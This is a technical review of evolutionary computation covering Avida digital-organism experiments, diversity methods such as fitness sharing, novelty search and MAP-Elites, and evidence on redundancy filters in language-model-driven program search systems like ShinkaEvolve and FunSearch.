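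Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, repeated the 2001 competitions and got the same outcome under the original conditions. But Avida assigns each organism a random starting priority, and the 2001 experiment had used one fixed set of priorities for all the competitions of a pair. When Comas and colleagues drew new priorities each time, the average mutation rate at which the slower strain began to win rose from 1.39 to 2.05 per copy, and one of the 12 pairs no longer showed a clear pattern. The switch is therefore well supported, but the mutation rate at which it happens depends on details unrelated to either program.

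It is less clear whether population size affects that rate. Comas and colleagues tried populations from 250 to 10,000 and found no general effect, but *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* (2013) reports a strong one. Other systems provide some evidence for the effect itself. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* (2024) describes a population of self-copying neural networks with a high mutation rate, in which lethal mutations became rarer over time. According to *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation* (2019), other researchers extended the Avida work to phage, viruses that infect bacteria.

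### What small populations gain and lose

Drift is usually bad for a population because it lets harmful variants take over and useful ones disappear, but it can also carry a population through a stage that selection would have blocked. In *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, LaBar and Adami (2016) looked for this effect in Avida. The ancestral program had only 15 instructions, barely enough to copy itself, so a population had to evolve longer programs before it could do anything new. They ran 100 populations at each of several sizes between 10 and 10,000 organisms, for 250,000 generations.

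Programs grew longest in the smallest and largest populations, reaching a median length of 35 instructions in populations of 10 organisms and 36 in populations of 10,000. They were shortest in populations of around 50. The median number of logic operations at the end was four in populations of 10, one in populations of 1,000 and 10,000, and zero in the rest.

Large populations produced enough mutants to include the rare inserted instructions that were immediately useful, whereas many of the insertions that spread in the smallest populations were slightly harmful. About 80% of insertions killed these short programs, and most of the others reduced fitness by 10% to 90%. By Kimura's formula, an insertion that reduces fitness by 20% has about a 0.9% chance of taking over a population of 10, but practically no chance in a population of 100. Ten organisms produce some 12,500 insertions in 250,000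 generations, so a few harmful ones were bound to spread, and later mutations could turn the extra instructions into something useful.

Gaining complexity this way risked extinction. Of the 100 populations of 10 programs, 47 died out, compared with one of the 100 populations of 20 and none with 30 or more. As programs grew longer, they made more copying errors, until all their offspring were defective. The medians leave out the extinct populations, so they make the small populations look more successful than they were.

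The small populations' advantage also depended on how the programs mutated. When LaBar and Adami made deletions nine times as common as insertions, as tends to happen in bacteria, only one population of 10 programs died out, but the small populations no longer became more complex than the others. Only the largest populations ended with a median above zero operations. When LaBar and Adami kept the mutation rate per program constant as programs grew, the populations of 10 all survived but ended with two operations instead of four. They also think the small populations' advantage depended on starting from a minimal ancestor, because large populations should find new operations faster when spare code is available from the start.

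In a later experiment, described in *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations*, LaBar and Adami (2017) removed the rewards for logic, so organisms could improve only by copying themselves faster. They ran 100 populations of 100 organisms and 100 populations of 10,000 for 100,000 generations. The small populations reached a median fitness of 1.85 and the large ones 2.05. The researchers then took the most common program from each population and let it evolve in ten new populations of 50 organisms for 1,000 generations. Programs from the small populations lost a median of 1% of their fitness, compared with 6% for those from the large populations.

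The difference came from which mutations were possible. In programs from large populations, 31% of single mutations were slightly harmful, reducing fitness by less than 5%, compared with 11% in programs from small populations. Drift can fix a slightly harmful mutation, but selection quickly removes a very harmful one even in a small population. The average effect of a mutation was the same in both groups, so the programs from small populations were not more tolerant of mutations in general, unlike those favored in survival of the flattest.

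LaBar and Adami argue that the small populations ended up robust because they could not stay on less robust fitness peaks, not because selection made them robust. If a small population gains fitness through many small steps, drift undoes them. In a control that supports this, they blocked all harmful mutations. Small populations then also reached a fitness of 2.05, and their programs lost 5% in the test instead of 1%.

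Their mathematical model gives the population size at which the switch occurs. Imagine a hill that a population climbs in two small steps, and another that is lower by an amount ε but takes one large step. The population spends more time on the lower hill if its size is below

N = 1 + ln(1/κ) / (2ε)

where κ is the proportion of mutations that are beneficial, divided by their average benefit. With κ = 0.01 and a lower hill that costs 1% of fitness, the switch comes at about 231 organisms. If the lower hill costs 10%, it comes at about 24, because a small population will not give up that much fitness for stability.

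Size matters less once a population is large enough. *A system for studying evolution of life-like virtual organisms* (2006) reports that, in a different simulation, larger populations reached higher fitness, but those above about 1,000 all evolved in much the same way.

### Identical strains that compete

Even when two halves of a population start out identical, the descendants of one half eventually replace those of the other. Wilke studied how this happens. In each run he filled a population with copies of one program, gave half of them a harmless inherited mark, and waited until only marked or only unmarked organisms remained. He used three programs and populations of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 organisms, with 100 runs for each combination and 0.75 mutations per copy.

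One program had reached a fitness peak and stopped improving. Neither half found anything better, so drift mostly decided which half won. But the losing half disappeared sooner than pure drift predicts, especially in larger populations. One half would lose its fittest members by chance, which left it slightly less fit than the other. This difference was below 1/N in a small population, but large enough for selection to act on in a big one. As the losing half shrank, it lost its best members even faster, a spiral that biologists call *mutational meltdown*.

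The second program was the handwritten ancestor, which was some distance from the nearest fitness peak. Improvements there were rare, so the half where one appeared first usually won.

Wilke had let the third program accumulate mutations until its fitness was a fifteenth of what it had been, so it had a lot of room to improve. Both halves improved quickly and took turns in the lead. This is the *Red Queen effect*, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. These contests were the shortest of all, because the constant changes of lead made the sizes of the two halves swing more widely, and one half soon became too small to recover.

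### Programs copied without error

Ordinary software copying is close to exact, because a computer can compare a copy with its original and copy again if they differ. Exact copying introduces no harmful mutations, so u is zero and the error threshold doesn't limit a program's length. Tolerating mutations gives a program no advantage, and meltdown cannot begin. The results on robustness and complexity therefore don't apply directly to exact copies.

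When Wilke switched off all mutations, drift remained, and one half of the population died out in about the time the theory of pure drift predicts.

A system in which a language model rewrites programs falls somewhere in between. It stores each program exactly but changes nearly every offspring, and the changes may lean in one direction. One rewrite can alter a whole program, so the mutation rates measured in Avida do not carry over, but the threshold calculation still applies if the system discards parents. Suppose a good program gets 1.5 times as many offspring as the others, but only 60% of its rewrites keep the advantage. It then has 0.9 good offspring for each offspring of an ordinary program, and the advantage fades from the population despite selection. A database that keeps the parent alongside its rewrites avoids this loss, at least until it fills up and has to delete programs.

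## How does a redundancy filter decide that two programs are the same?

A database that keeps every parent alongside its rewrites soon fills with nearly identical programs. Deleting the lowest scorers does not remove them, because near-copies of the best program all score well. A redundancy filter can remove them, but which ones it removes depends on how it measures similarity.

### One pair of programs, several verdicts

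Program A finds the largest number in a list:

```
best = 0
for n in numbers:
    if n > best: best = n
return best
```

Program B differs from program A only in its first line, `best = numbers[0]`, which starts from the first number in the list instead of zero. Whether A and B count as duplicates depends on the test.

| What the filter compares | Verdict on A and B |
|---|---|
| Exact code | Different |
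| Code distance, if up to a fifth of the symbols may differ | The same |
| Behaviour on every possible list | Different |
| Vector of scores on three lists of positive numbers | The same |
| Total score on five lists | The same |
| Vector of scores on the same five lists | Different |

*Code distance* is the smallest number of symbol insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one program into the other. Here it is three, or 14% of the 21 symbols in B.

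A *vector of test scores* records a program's result on each test separately. On three lists of positive numbers, both programs score (1, 1, 1). Suppose a designer adds a list containing only −3 and −1, and an empty list for which the right answer is 0. A returns 0 for both and scores (1, 1, 1, 0, 1). B correctly returns −1 for the first list but crashes on the empty one, so it scores (1, 1, 1, 1, 0). Both total 4, so a filter that compares totals would discard one of them even though they have different faults.

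A filter that compares programs' code can give a different result from one that compares their behaviour. Collins (2006), in *Finding needles in haystacks is harder with neutrality*, points out that terms in a chain of XOR and EQ operations, which check whether two inputs differ or agree, can appear in any order without changing the result. Two such chains may therefore do the same thing while sharing few symbols in the same positions. Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, expects the best solutions for widely different behaviours to have similar code, because good solutions have much in common. A filter that requires a large difference in code could therefore delete programs that do different jobs.

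A redundancy filter compares the programs' behaviour on a sample of inputs or measures a few traits, such as running time. Some recent systems compare numerical summaries of the code or ask a language model to judge. These methods are approximate because no procedure can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they behave the same on all inputs.

### Exact duplicates

The simplest filter computes a short number, called a hash, from the text of each new program and looks it up in a table of hashes of the programs already in the database. If the hash is there, the program is almost certainly a copy, and the system discards it. The lookup takes about as long for a million stored programs as for ten.

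In the four-place store from the start of this report, this filter would keep one 10-second program and the 8-second one. The faster program could no longer fill the store with exact copies of itself. But a copy with a renamed variable or an extra comment would get through. A system can catch these by deleting comments and renaming variables in a standard way before it computes the hash. It would still store A and B as two programs, and a version of A with a useless extra line as a third.

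### Crowding

Kenneth De Jong's *crowding*, from 1975, applies the similarity test when a new program needs a place in the population. It draws a few existing programs at random and deletes the one most similar to the new one.

Suppose 90% of a large population is of kind X and 10% is of kind Y, newcomers arrive in the same proportions, and the algorithm draws three programs for each newcomer and replaces the one most similar to it. A newcomer of kind X displaces a Y only if all three are Ys, which happens once in 1,000 draws. A newcomer of kind Y displaces an X if all three are Xs, which happens 73% of the time. Out of 10,000 newcomers, 9 take a place from kind Y and 729 take a place from kind X. If the algorithm deleted programs at random, Y would gain 900 places and lose 900, so crowding makes the rarer kind grow without using scores.

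In a later version, deterministic crowding, each offspring competes with the more similar of its two parents, and the higher scorer stays. As long as offspring resemble their parents, Xs replace Xs and Ys replace Ys, so neither kind can eliminate the other, though neither gains from being rare.

### Fitness sharing

Under *fitness sharing*, which David Goldberg and Jon Richardson introduced in 1987, similar programs divide their reward. The procedure lowers each program's score according to how many others are near it:

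shared score of i = f_i / m_i, where m_i = Σ_j sh(d_ij)

Here f_i is the program's raw score, and d_ij is its distance from program j, in code or in behaviour. The sum m_i, called the niche count, includes the program itself. A *niche* is a part of the population or environment with its own task or resource, within which variants mainly compete. The sharing function sh fades with distance:

sh(d) = 1 − (d / r)^α if d < r, and 0 otherwise

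An identical program adds 1 to the count, and a program at distance r or more adds nothing. The designer chooses the radius r and the exponent α, which is often 1.

In a population of 91 programs, 90 are identical copies that score 10, and one is a variant that scores 2 and lies outside their radius. Each copy has a niche count of 90, so sharing reduces its score to 10/90, or about 0.11. The variant has a niche count of 1 and keeps its score of 2. Under fitness-proportional selection, the variant could expect about 0.2 copies in the next generation of 91 without sharing and about 15 with it.

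Its growth levels off at about 15 copies, which share a score of 2 and so get about 0.13 each. The 76 copies of the other program also get about 0.13 each, so the two kinds are in balance. If chance cuts the smaller group to 5, each member scores 0.4 and the next generation restores the group to about 15. A kind's shared scores add up to its raw score however many copies it has, so each kind's share of the population settles in proportion to its raw score, here 83% and 17%.

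Under sharing, a variant's fitness falls as the variant becomes common, which biologists call *negative frequency-dependent selection*. This can keep several kinds of program in a population indefinitely, but it lowers the average raw score. In the example, the average falls from 9.9 to 8.7 because a sixth of the places now go to a program that scores 2.

The balance also depends on the rule that picks parents. The result of a tournament of two depends only on which score is higher, so the lone variant and its copies win nearly every tournament they enter until they pass a sixth of the population. After that, they lose nearly every tournament against the larger group. If the numbers matched expectations exactly, the variant's share would keep swinging between about 3% and 30%.

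The radius matters at least as much. If the designer doubles it, the lone variant lies halfway inside, and each of the 90 copies adds 0.5 to its niche count. That raises the count to 46 and lowers the variant's score to 0.04, while the copies still score 0.11 each. The variant used to score 18 times as much as its rivals and now scores less than half as much, although neither program has changed. Niche counts also take a lot of computation, since a population of 1,000 has 499,500 pairs of programs to compare in every generation.

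### Novelty search

*Novelty search* rewards programs for being rare and ignores performance entirely. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* gives the usual measure of rarity, a program's average distance in behaviour from its k nearest neighbours. The neighbours come from the current population and from an *archive* of past variants.

If programs steer a robot through a maze, a program's behaviour can be the spot where its robot stops. Its novelty is the average distance from that spot to the three nearest spots where other robots stopped. If those are 0, 1 and 2 steps away, the novelty is 1. If they are 8, 9 and 10 steps away, it is 9, even if the robot ended up farther from the exit. The most novel programs become parents. The ordinary score is used only to stop the search when a program solves the task.

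Novelty search can work better than rewarding progress when the score for progress is misleading. If a maze has a dead end right beside the exit, scoring robots by their closeness to the exit fills the population with robots that drive into the dead end. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compared the two approaches on maze navigation and on teaching a two-legged figure to walk, and novelty search did significantly better on both. They concluded that methods which ignore the objective solve some problems best. This conclusion applies to tasks where a few numbers capture the behaviour that matters. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, note that novelty search works poorly when the range of possible behaviours is very large, because there are then endless ways to be different without being useful.

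Mouret and Clune also explain that the archive is necessary because, without a record of where it has been, a population can leave a crowded region for an empty one, crowd that one too, and then return to the first. An archive limits this cycling but doesn't eliminate it.

### MAP-Elites

Lehman and Stanley later joined novelty to performance by letting each individual compete on performance only with its 15 nearest neighbours in behaviour. Otherwise, Mouret and Clune explain, the comparison would be like racing butterflies against bears. Their own algorithm, *MAP-Elites*, replaces the neighbours with a fixed grid:

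1. The user chooses a score and a few traits, then divides the range of each trait into bands. Every combination of bands is a cell.
2. The algorithm generates some random programs, measures them and puts each in its cell. If several belong in one cell, only the best stays.
3. It picks a filled cell at random and alters a copy of the program there.
4. It scores the offspring and measures its traits. If the matching cell is empty, or its occupant scores lower, the offspring moves in and any occupant is lost. Otherwise the algorithm discards the offspring.
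5. It returns to step 3.

A filter that groups programs into cells by their traits treats two programs as the same if they fall in the same cell, whatever their code looks like. Suppose the programs sort lists, and the traits are code length and memory use. A new program that scores 3 stays if its cell is empty, while one that scores 8 is removed if the program already in its cell scores 9. The borders between cells are arbitrary. With a border at 50 lines, programs of 49 and 51 lines count as different, while programs of 51 and 99 lines may share a cell.

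Each filled cell is equally likely to supply a parent, so the lone variant from the fitness-sharing example would produce half of all offspring, compared with a sixth under sharing. Performance affects selection only within a cell. Checking a program takes one lookup, whereas novelty search has to find each program's nearest neighbours in every generation.

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to report whether a particular kind of pattern was present on both halves of an eight-pixel image. The grid sorted the networks by connection cost and by how far they divided into separate modules. They compared MAP-Elites with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, novelty search with local competition and random sampling, running each method 20 times with the same number of evaluations. MAP-Elites filled more cells and filled them with better networks. It also found the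 best single network, although the ordinary algorithm searched only for that. Mouret and Clune suggest that the ordinary algorithm did worse because it had no pressure for diversity on a task where the score is misleading, so this result should not be taken as typical. They also called the experiments preliminary and said that they would redo all of them.

Most networks had a parent from a nearby cell, but when Mouret and Clune traced four networks back to the start, the lines of descent crossed many parts of the grid. Networks that were best in one cell served as *stepping stones*, intermediate variants that led the search to better networks in another cell. A filter that kept only the highest scorers overall would have deleted many of these stepping stones.

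### Organisms that use up their rewards

Digital organisms can reach a similar balance without anyone measuring how alike they are. In earlier Avida experiments, an organism that performed a logic function got the same reward however many others performed it. In 2002, Tim Cooper and Charles Ofria described a set-up in which organisms use up the rewards. Chow, Wilke and colleagues used it in *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms* (2004) to test whether one ancestor would give rise to several coexisting species.

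One experiment supplied nine resources, one for each of nine logic functions. Each resource flowed in at a constant rate and drained away in proportion to how much was left, and organisms that performed the matching function consumed it. If n organisms use nearly all of the inflow, each gets roughly 1/n of it, which is the same share that fitness sharing gives each of n identical programs.

Every population had 3,000 organisms and no spatial structure, so a newborn replaced a randomly chosen organism. The ancestor could copy itself but performed no logic functions. Chow and colleagues varied the inflow over six orders of magnitude, with 25 runs at each rate and an average of 0.5 mutations per copy. They defined a species as a cluster of organisms separated by only a few steps of descent.

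The number of species was highest at intermediate resource inflow, where up to six lived together. When resources were very scarce, performing a logic function used more energy than it brought in, and the population stayed with the basic energy supply its ancestor had used. When resources were very abundant, consumption hardly reduced them, so being rare gave no advantage and the fastest copier took over. In one community of six, one species used a single resource and another used five, and each of the six took a larger share of at least one resource than any other species did.

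To check that the community was stable without new mutations, Chow and colleagues reintroduced species in small numbers. The rare species increased, and all six soon settled at steady numbers.

Occasionally a newly evolved species outcompeted two old ones at once, though the number of species usually recovered later. Olson (2013), in *Evolving ecosystems can change more than previously thought*, let Avida ecosystems evolve for 500,000 updates (Avida's unit of time, here about 60,000 generations), recorded the species, and then ran the ecosystems for as long again. By the end, the species had changed drastically. Competition for resources can therefore preserve variety without preserving any particular program, and a fitness-sharing rule should do the same when variation keeps supplying new programs.

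### Routes through neutral variants

A filter that compares behaviour or scores deletes neutral variants because they do nothing new. Critics object that two programs with the same behaviour may be able to produce different offspring, so deleting one can prevent a better program from evolving.

Galván-López, Poli and colleagues (2011), in *Neutrality in evolutionary algorithms… What do we know?*, give the example of the program X1 AND (X1 OR X2), which always gives the same answer as the program X1. A behaviour filter would keep only one of them. But if a mutation turns AND into XOR, the longer program outputs 1 only when X1 is 0 and X2 is 1, and no change to a single symbol of the shorter program produces that behaviour. Programs that score the same and differ by one mutation form a *neutral network*, and a population can drift along it until some member is one step from an improvement.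 Experiments on computer models of RNA folding support this idea. According to the review, Martijn Huynen and his co-workers followed neutral mutations from one molecule to the next and found that the number of new shapes they came across rose steadily.

The main experiments with programs used Cartesian genetic programming, in which a program is a row of numbered units. Each unit applies one operation to two values, which can be original inputs or the results of earlier units. The computer traces back from the output unit and ignores any units that don't feed it, directly or through other units, so mutations in the ignored units have no effect until a later mutation connects them. Tina Yu and Julian Miller used this to control how much of this neutral change a search could accumulate. In *Neutrality and the Evolvability of Boolean Function Landscape* (2001), they searched for programs that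 could detect whether an even number of three inputs were 1. Galván-López and colleagues report that, at every mutation rate, the search succeeded more often when more neutral change was present.

Yu and Miller (2002), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks is not Hard with Neutrality*, tested harder problems, including the same task with 12 inputs. They let programs use only the EQ operation, or EQ and XOR. With these operations a program gets either every case right or exactly half of them, so the search has no partial successes to build on. Each iteration made four mutated copies of one parent. With the best settings, more than 55% of runs found a solution within 10,000 iterations, which is at most 40,000 programs. Random sampling of the same kind of program found no solutions. Across four problems, Yu and Miller concluded that neutral networks usually helped and otherwise did no harm.

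Collins disputed both conclusions by counting the solutions. An EQ formula solves the 12-input problem if every input appears in it an odd number of times. Among all formulas with up to 100 operations, 0.003756% do so. The chance that 40,000 evenly spread random formulas include at least one solution is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.00003756)^40,000 ≈ 0.78

Random search should succeed 78% of the time, compared with the 55% that Yu and Miller reported. Collins could not reproduce their figure. He then wrote a simple sampler without inactive units that tried short and long formulas about equally often. Over 100 million trials, about one formula in 5,000 was a solution, so 40,000 trials would succeed more than 99% of the time.

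Inactive units were the cause. A program of 100 units typically had only about 10 active, but a solution needs at least 11 operations to combine 12 inputs, so most of the search went into formulas that were too short to be correct. When Collins lengthened the programs to 1,000 units, about 48 were typically active and the success rate rose considerably. Random sampling in Yu and Miller's comparison also failed because they sampled from programs with the same bias toward short formulas.

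This is strong evidence against the claim that neutrality does no harm. It is less informative about filters, because on this problem every change is neutral until a solution appears. Success depends on which formulas the search happens to try, and there is no gradual improvement for a filter to interrupt. Collins conceded that the bias towards short formulas might help on problems where programs can assemble small useful pieces and raise their score along the way, but he had not tested this. He presented his paper as a warning about biased sampling, not as a critique of Yu and Miller.

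Yu and Miller defended neutrality on narrower grounds in *Through the Interaction of Neutral and Adaptive Mutations*, a later paper on the same 12-input problem. They argued from the ratio of neutral to adaptive mutations that the two kinds together adjust how widely a search explores. They also said that the benefits depend closely on how a designer implements neutrality, and cautioned against general claims for or against it. This position is weaker than the earlier conclusion that neutrality usually helps and never hurts.

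Other experiments suggest why the results conflict. In their review, Galván-López and colleagues describe work by Wolfgang Banzhaf and André Leier, who examined every program in a small Boolean search space and concluded that neutral networks help only if they are closely intertwined, so that a search can pass easily from one to another. Leonardo Vanneschi and colleagues compared sets of operations for the two-input parity problem. With NAND alone, neutral steps were very unlikely to lead to better programs, but with XOR and NOT the opposite was true. Julian Miller and a colleague got their best results with large amounts of inactive code but could not say why. Galván-López and colleagues found no conclusive answer overall, partly because studies had added neutrality in radically different ways and often reported only success rates.

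A filter can leave these routes open without keeping every neutral variant. A MAP-Elites grid can hold one program per cell and still let that program drift if a newcomer with an equal score replaces the occupant. In the procedure Mouret and Clune describe, only a higher scorer replaces the occupant, so a neutral variant in the same cell always disappears. Their printed code follows the same rule, but the comment beside it allows replacement on a tie. A designer can compare the two rules on the problem at hand by changing one symbol, from < to ≤.

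## Do redundancy filters help when a language model writes the variants?

With a classical variation operator, near-duplicates accumulate mainly because selection keeps copying the best program. A language model can also produce duplicates by repeating an earlier edit or undoing the last one. If it does this often, the population loses variety even without selection, and the system wastes compute rerunning programs it has already scored.

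### Rewriting without selection

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) measured how often language models repeat themselves. They gave a model a program, asked for a changed version, fed that version back, and repeated this for 300 steps. Every valid program went on to the next step regardless of how well it worked, so there was no selection. In the Price equation, all the change would come from the second term, the difference between parent and copy.

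The programs steer an agent around a grid and are written in a language of 17 words. These cover conditions and loops, logical operators, four actions, and sensors that detect a wall, a hazard, a resource or an empty cell in a given direction. The researchers also recorded each program's *skeleton*, which keeps the arrangement of conditions and loops but replaces the details with placeholders. "If there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward" has the same skeleton as "if there is a hazard on the right, do nothing, otherwise turn left".

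The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model. Gurkan and colleagues ran 150 chains, one for each combination of 50 wordings of the request and three starting programs. In 71% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 100 different programs in 300 steps. In 87%, it produced fewer than 20 different skeletons, so over 93% of the steps in those chains returned to a skeleton the chain had already visited.

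A comparison set of 150 chains started from the same programs but used a classical operator, which replaces a random part of the program with a randomly generated one. These chains visited about 143 skeletons each, while the median language-model chain visited about ten. Even with random mutation, about half the time a chain returned to a skeleton it had already visited.

The wording of the request made a large difference. The researchers picked four wordings that had given very different results and ran 30 more chains with each, all from the same starting program.

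| Request, or operator | Different programs | Different skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| "slightly restructured" | 44 | 16 |
| "a small mutation applied" | 52 | 1.7 |
| Random mutation (from the main experiment) | 270 | 143 |

With the first wording, the model explored as widely as random mutation. Part of the contrast arises because a model asked for a small change should leave the skeleton alone. But small changes don't have to lead back to old programs. A skeleton with one two-way condition and one loop, like the example in the paper, fits more than 9,000 programs, yet chains that kept to a single skeleton still repeated themselves most of the time. Some ended up alternating between two programs. Gurkan and colleagues could not predict which wordings would work, because requests that meant nearly the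 same thing often gave very different results. They suggest running such chains before a search to find a wording that keeps the model exploring. The model would then generate fewer repeats, whereas a filter can only discard them afterward.

The results also depended on the model. The researchers tried seven models with the four wordings. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs, all with the same skeleton. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on produced up to 301 programs and 225 skeletons, far more than random mutation did. The researchers call convergence robust across conditions, but this result shows that some models largely did not converge. The ranking of the models is uncertain because the researchers ran only one chain per combination of model and wording. All seven models were either small or from 2025, so stronger ones may behave differently.

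The small language limits the result in other ways. In Python, a model can import a library, define a function or switch to a different algorithm, and a 17-word language has no counterpart to any of these. Models have also seen far more Python in training. There is some evidence of convergence in ordinary code, though. Gurkan and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Peitek, Hess and Apel in which models repeatedly rewrote code to make it more readable. The first rewrites changed the code a lot, later versions became more and more alike, and some alternated between a few variants. But that task has a natural end point, because code can only become so readable.

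The analysis also compared only code. Swapping left for right keeps the skeleton but can reverse what the agent does, so a population with few skeletons may still behave in many ways. The model saw only one program at a time, without scores. A system with a database can show the model several programs, or go back to an earlier parent when a line of rewrites stops producing anything new.

### How current systems filter

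Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, describe an open-source system from the company Sakana AI that checks a new program before running it:

1. An embedding model turns the editable part of the program into a list of numbers. Similar pieces of code get similar lists.
2. The system compares this list with those of the programs on the same island. It uses *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.
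3. If the highest similarity is at most 0.95, the system runs and scores the program.
4. If it is higher, a second language model compares the new program with its closest match and judges whether they differ in a meaningful way.
5. If they don't, the system rejects the program without running it and asks for another.

The second model is there for pairs like programs A and B from the previous section. Their lists would probably be more than 0.95 similar, but only B handles negative numbers correctly.

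Another kind of filter needs no model. It cuts each program into overlapping runs of symbols, called *shingles*, and measures the fraction of distinct shingles that appear in both programs. With runs of three symbols, A has 16 shingles and B has 19. They share 13 out of 22 distinct ones, so the similarity is 59%. To save time, the filter hashes each shingle to a number and keeps only a few of the smallest numbers for each program, which is enough to estimate the fraction. Renaming a variable changes many shingles, so this filter misses some duplicates that a language model would catch.

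On each island, FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, grouped programs with identical scores on every test input into one cluster, without comparing their code. To pick a parent, it chose a cluster at random, favouring high scores, and then a program from that cluster, favouring short ones. A cluster of 500 programs was therefore no more likely to supply a parent than a single program with the same score. FunSearch also periodically erased the worst half of its islands and restarted each erased island from a good program on a surviving one. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, drew on both islands and MAP-Elites, a grid that keeps the best program in each cell.

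Islands preserve variety without any similarity test. ShinkaEvolve picks each parent from an island chosen at random with equal odds, and never lets an island's best program migrate. *CUCo* (Varadharajan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses both islands and a MAP-Elites archive to write code for graphics processors. Its islands periodically exchange high-scoring programs, and the model can also combine a program with one from the archive.

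### What ShinkaEvolve's filter contributed

Lange and colleagues tested their filter with an *ablation*, an experiment that removes part of a system to see how the results change. The task was to fit 26 circles into a square while maximizing the sum of their radii. They compared the system with no filter, with a filter that rejected every program above 0.95 similarity, and with a filter that also used the second model. They report that the similarity test gave substantial gains and that the second model added little.

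This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The paper shows curves for a single task and doesn't state how many runs lie behind them or how large the gain was. In the same set of ablations, it describes the gain from adaptively choosing among several language models as slight in a figure caption but significant in the text. Lange and colleagues report that the full system beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing within 150 evaluations, while earlier systems typically needed thousands. They don't say how many evaluations the filter saved, and the full system also had a different rule for picking parents, several language models and a running summary of what had worked. In another demonstration, the system improved existing solutions to programming-contest problems by about 2.3%, apparently without the filter, since the listed settings include no embedding model or similarity threshold.

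How much a filter can save depends on the price of scoring. Suppose a request to the model costs c, scoring a program costs E, and a fraction d of the programs are duplicates. If the filter catches every duplicate and costs almost nothing to run, each new program costs

without a filter: (c + E) / (1 − d)
with a filter: c / (1 − d) + E

A redundancy filter saves more money when scoring is expensive. If half the programs are duplicates and each request costs 5 cents, the filter lowers the cost of a new program from $20.10 to $10.10 when scoring costs $10, but saves only a tenth of a cent when scoring costs a tenth of a cent. Scoring was expensive in one ShinkaEvolve task, where each candidate required training a language model with 556 million parameters on about two billion tokens (pieces of text). That search ran for only 30 iterations.

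### A test on more tasks

Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, tested filters more broadly and found no consistent gain. They built 12 systems by combining four ways of asking a model for a new program with three ways of picking parents. Each system held up to 15 programs and deleted the worst when it exceeded that limit. The tasks were circle packing, finding a short route through 100 cities, writing a prompt for solving school maths problems, and two cloud computing problems. One of the cloud problems, Can't Be Late, is to finish a job before a deadline on cheap machines that may be taken away.

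The researchers then added one of five filters to each system. Two of the filters rejected any program above a set similarity, 0.95 for one and 0.8 for the other. Two more combined these thresholds with a second model's judgement, and the fifth rejected only exact copies. Every run on a task had the same token budget. The table shows the average best result of the 12 systems, with 95% confidence intervals, for some pairings of task and model.

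| Task and model | No filter | Similarity 0.95 | Similarity 0.8 | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route length, Gemini 3.5 Flash (lower is better) | 1,719 ± 16 | 1,777 ± 29 | 1,775 ± 17 | 1,721 ± 12 |
| Route length, GPT-OSS 120B (lower is better) | 5,399 ± 1,645 | 4,162 ± 1,036 | 4,112 ± 1,056 | 5,210 ± 1,558 |
| Circle packing, GPT-OSS 120B (higher is better) | 2.44 ± 0.08 | 2.19 ± 0.38 | 2.34 ± 0.26 | 2.04 ± 0.44 |
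| Circle packing, Gemini 2.5 Flash (higher is better) | 1.58 ± 0.31 | 1.84 ± 0.37 | 1.73 ± 0.36 | 1.44 ± 0.38 |
| Can't Be Late cost in dollars, Gemini 3.7 Flash (lower is better) | 91.94 ± 2.75 | 95.79 ± 2.98 | 91.68 ± 2.81 | 93.93 ± 3.34 |

The study's main results cover one model for each task, which makes 25 comparisons between a filter and no filter. A filter did better by more than rounding in only one of them, saving 26 cents on a cost of about 92 dollars. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the two similarity thresholds made the routes about 3% longer, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. Filters did better with models that had done badly without them. Without a filter, GPT-OSS found routes three times as long as Gemini's. Both thresholds shortened them by about a quarter, although those intervals overlap.

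Sakarvadia and colleagues suggest that a search that has settled on poor programs needs to be pushed away from them, while one that has found good programs does better by refining them, which would fit this pattern. On one of the cloud tasks, the searches that ended with high scores also lost most of their variety over time.

A similarity filter can also block refinements. The filters in this study reject a new program that resembles one in the population, even if the new one scores higher. If changing a constant improves a circle-packing program but leaves it 97% similar to the original, the better version cannot become a parent. A MAP-Elites grid would have replaced the original with the better version.

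The study has two important weaknesses. Each average combines single results from 12 different systems, so the effects of luck and design are hard to separate. The filters also changed the populations only slightly. Sakarvadia and colleagues measured diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between programs. Averaged over the five filters, it rose from 0.26 to 0.27 in circle packing and from 0.095 to 0.100 on the route task, and it fell from 0.40 to 0.38 for prompts. The experiment is therefore a good test of these particular filters, but it provides less evidence about methods that would spread a population out much further.

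It also measured resource use differently from ShinkaEvolve. Lange and colleagues counted evaluations, which exclude programs their filter rejects, while Sakarvadia and colleagues counted tokens, which the model also uses on rejected programs. In Sakarvadia and colleagues' general description, a system scores a new program before deciding whether to admit it, so the filter wouldn't save evaluations either. The two findings are compatible if the filter mainly helps by avoiding running duplicates.

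### Better starting programs

Of the possible sources of improvement, starting programs have the strongest evidence. Sakarvadia and colleagues found that the median score of a search's first 15 programs tended to predict its final result. To test whether better starting programs caused better results, they split the token budget into two stages. In the first, the model rewrote the original program many times without seeing its other attempts. The 15 best results then became the starting population for an ordinary search.

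This two-stage method beat both the ordinary search and independent rewriting alone on every task, with the same total budget, when the second stage had enough tokens. Sakarvadia and colleagues also gave the best program from a first stage to three published systems, including ShinkaEvolve, which raised their scores by 2% to 21%. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers set the rule for ending the first stage after looking at curves from the same tasks.

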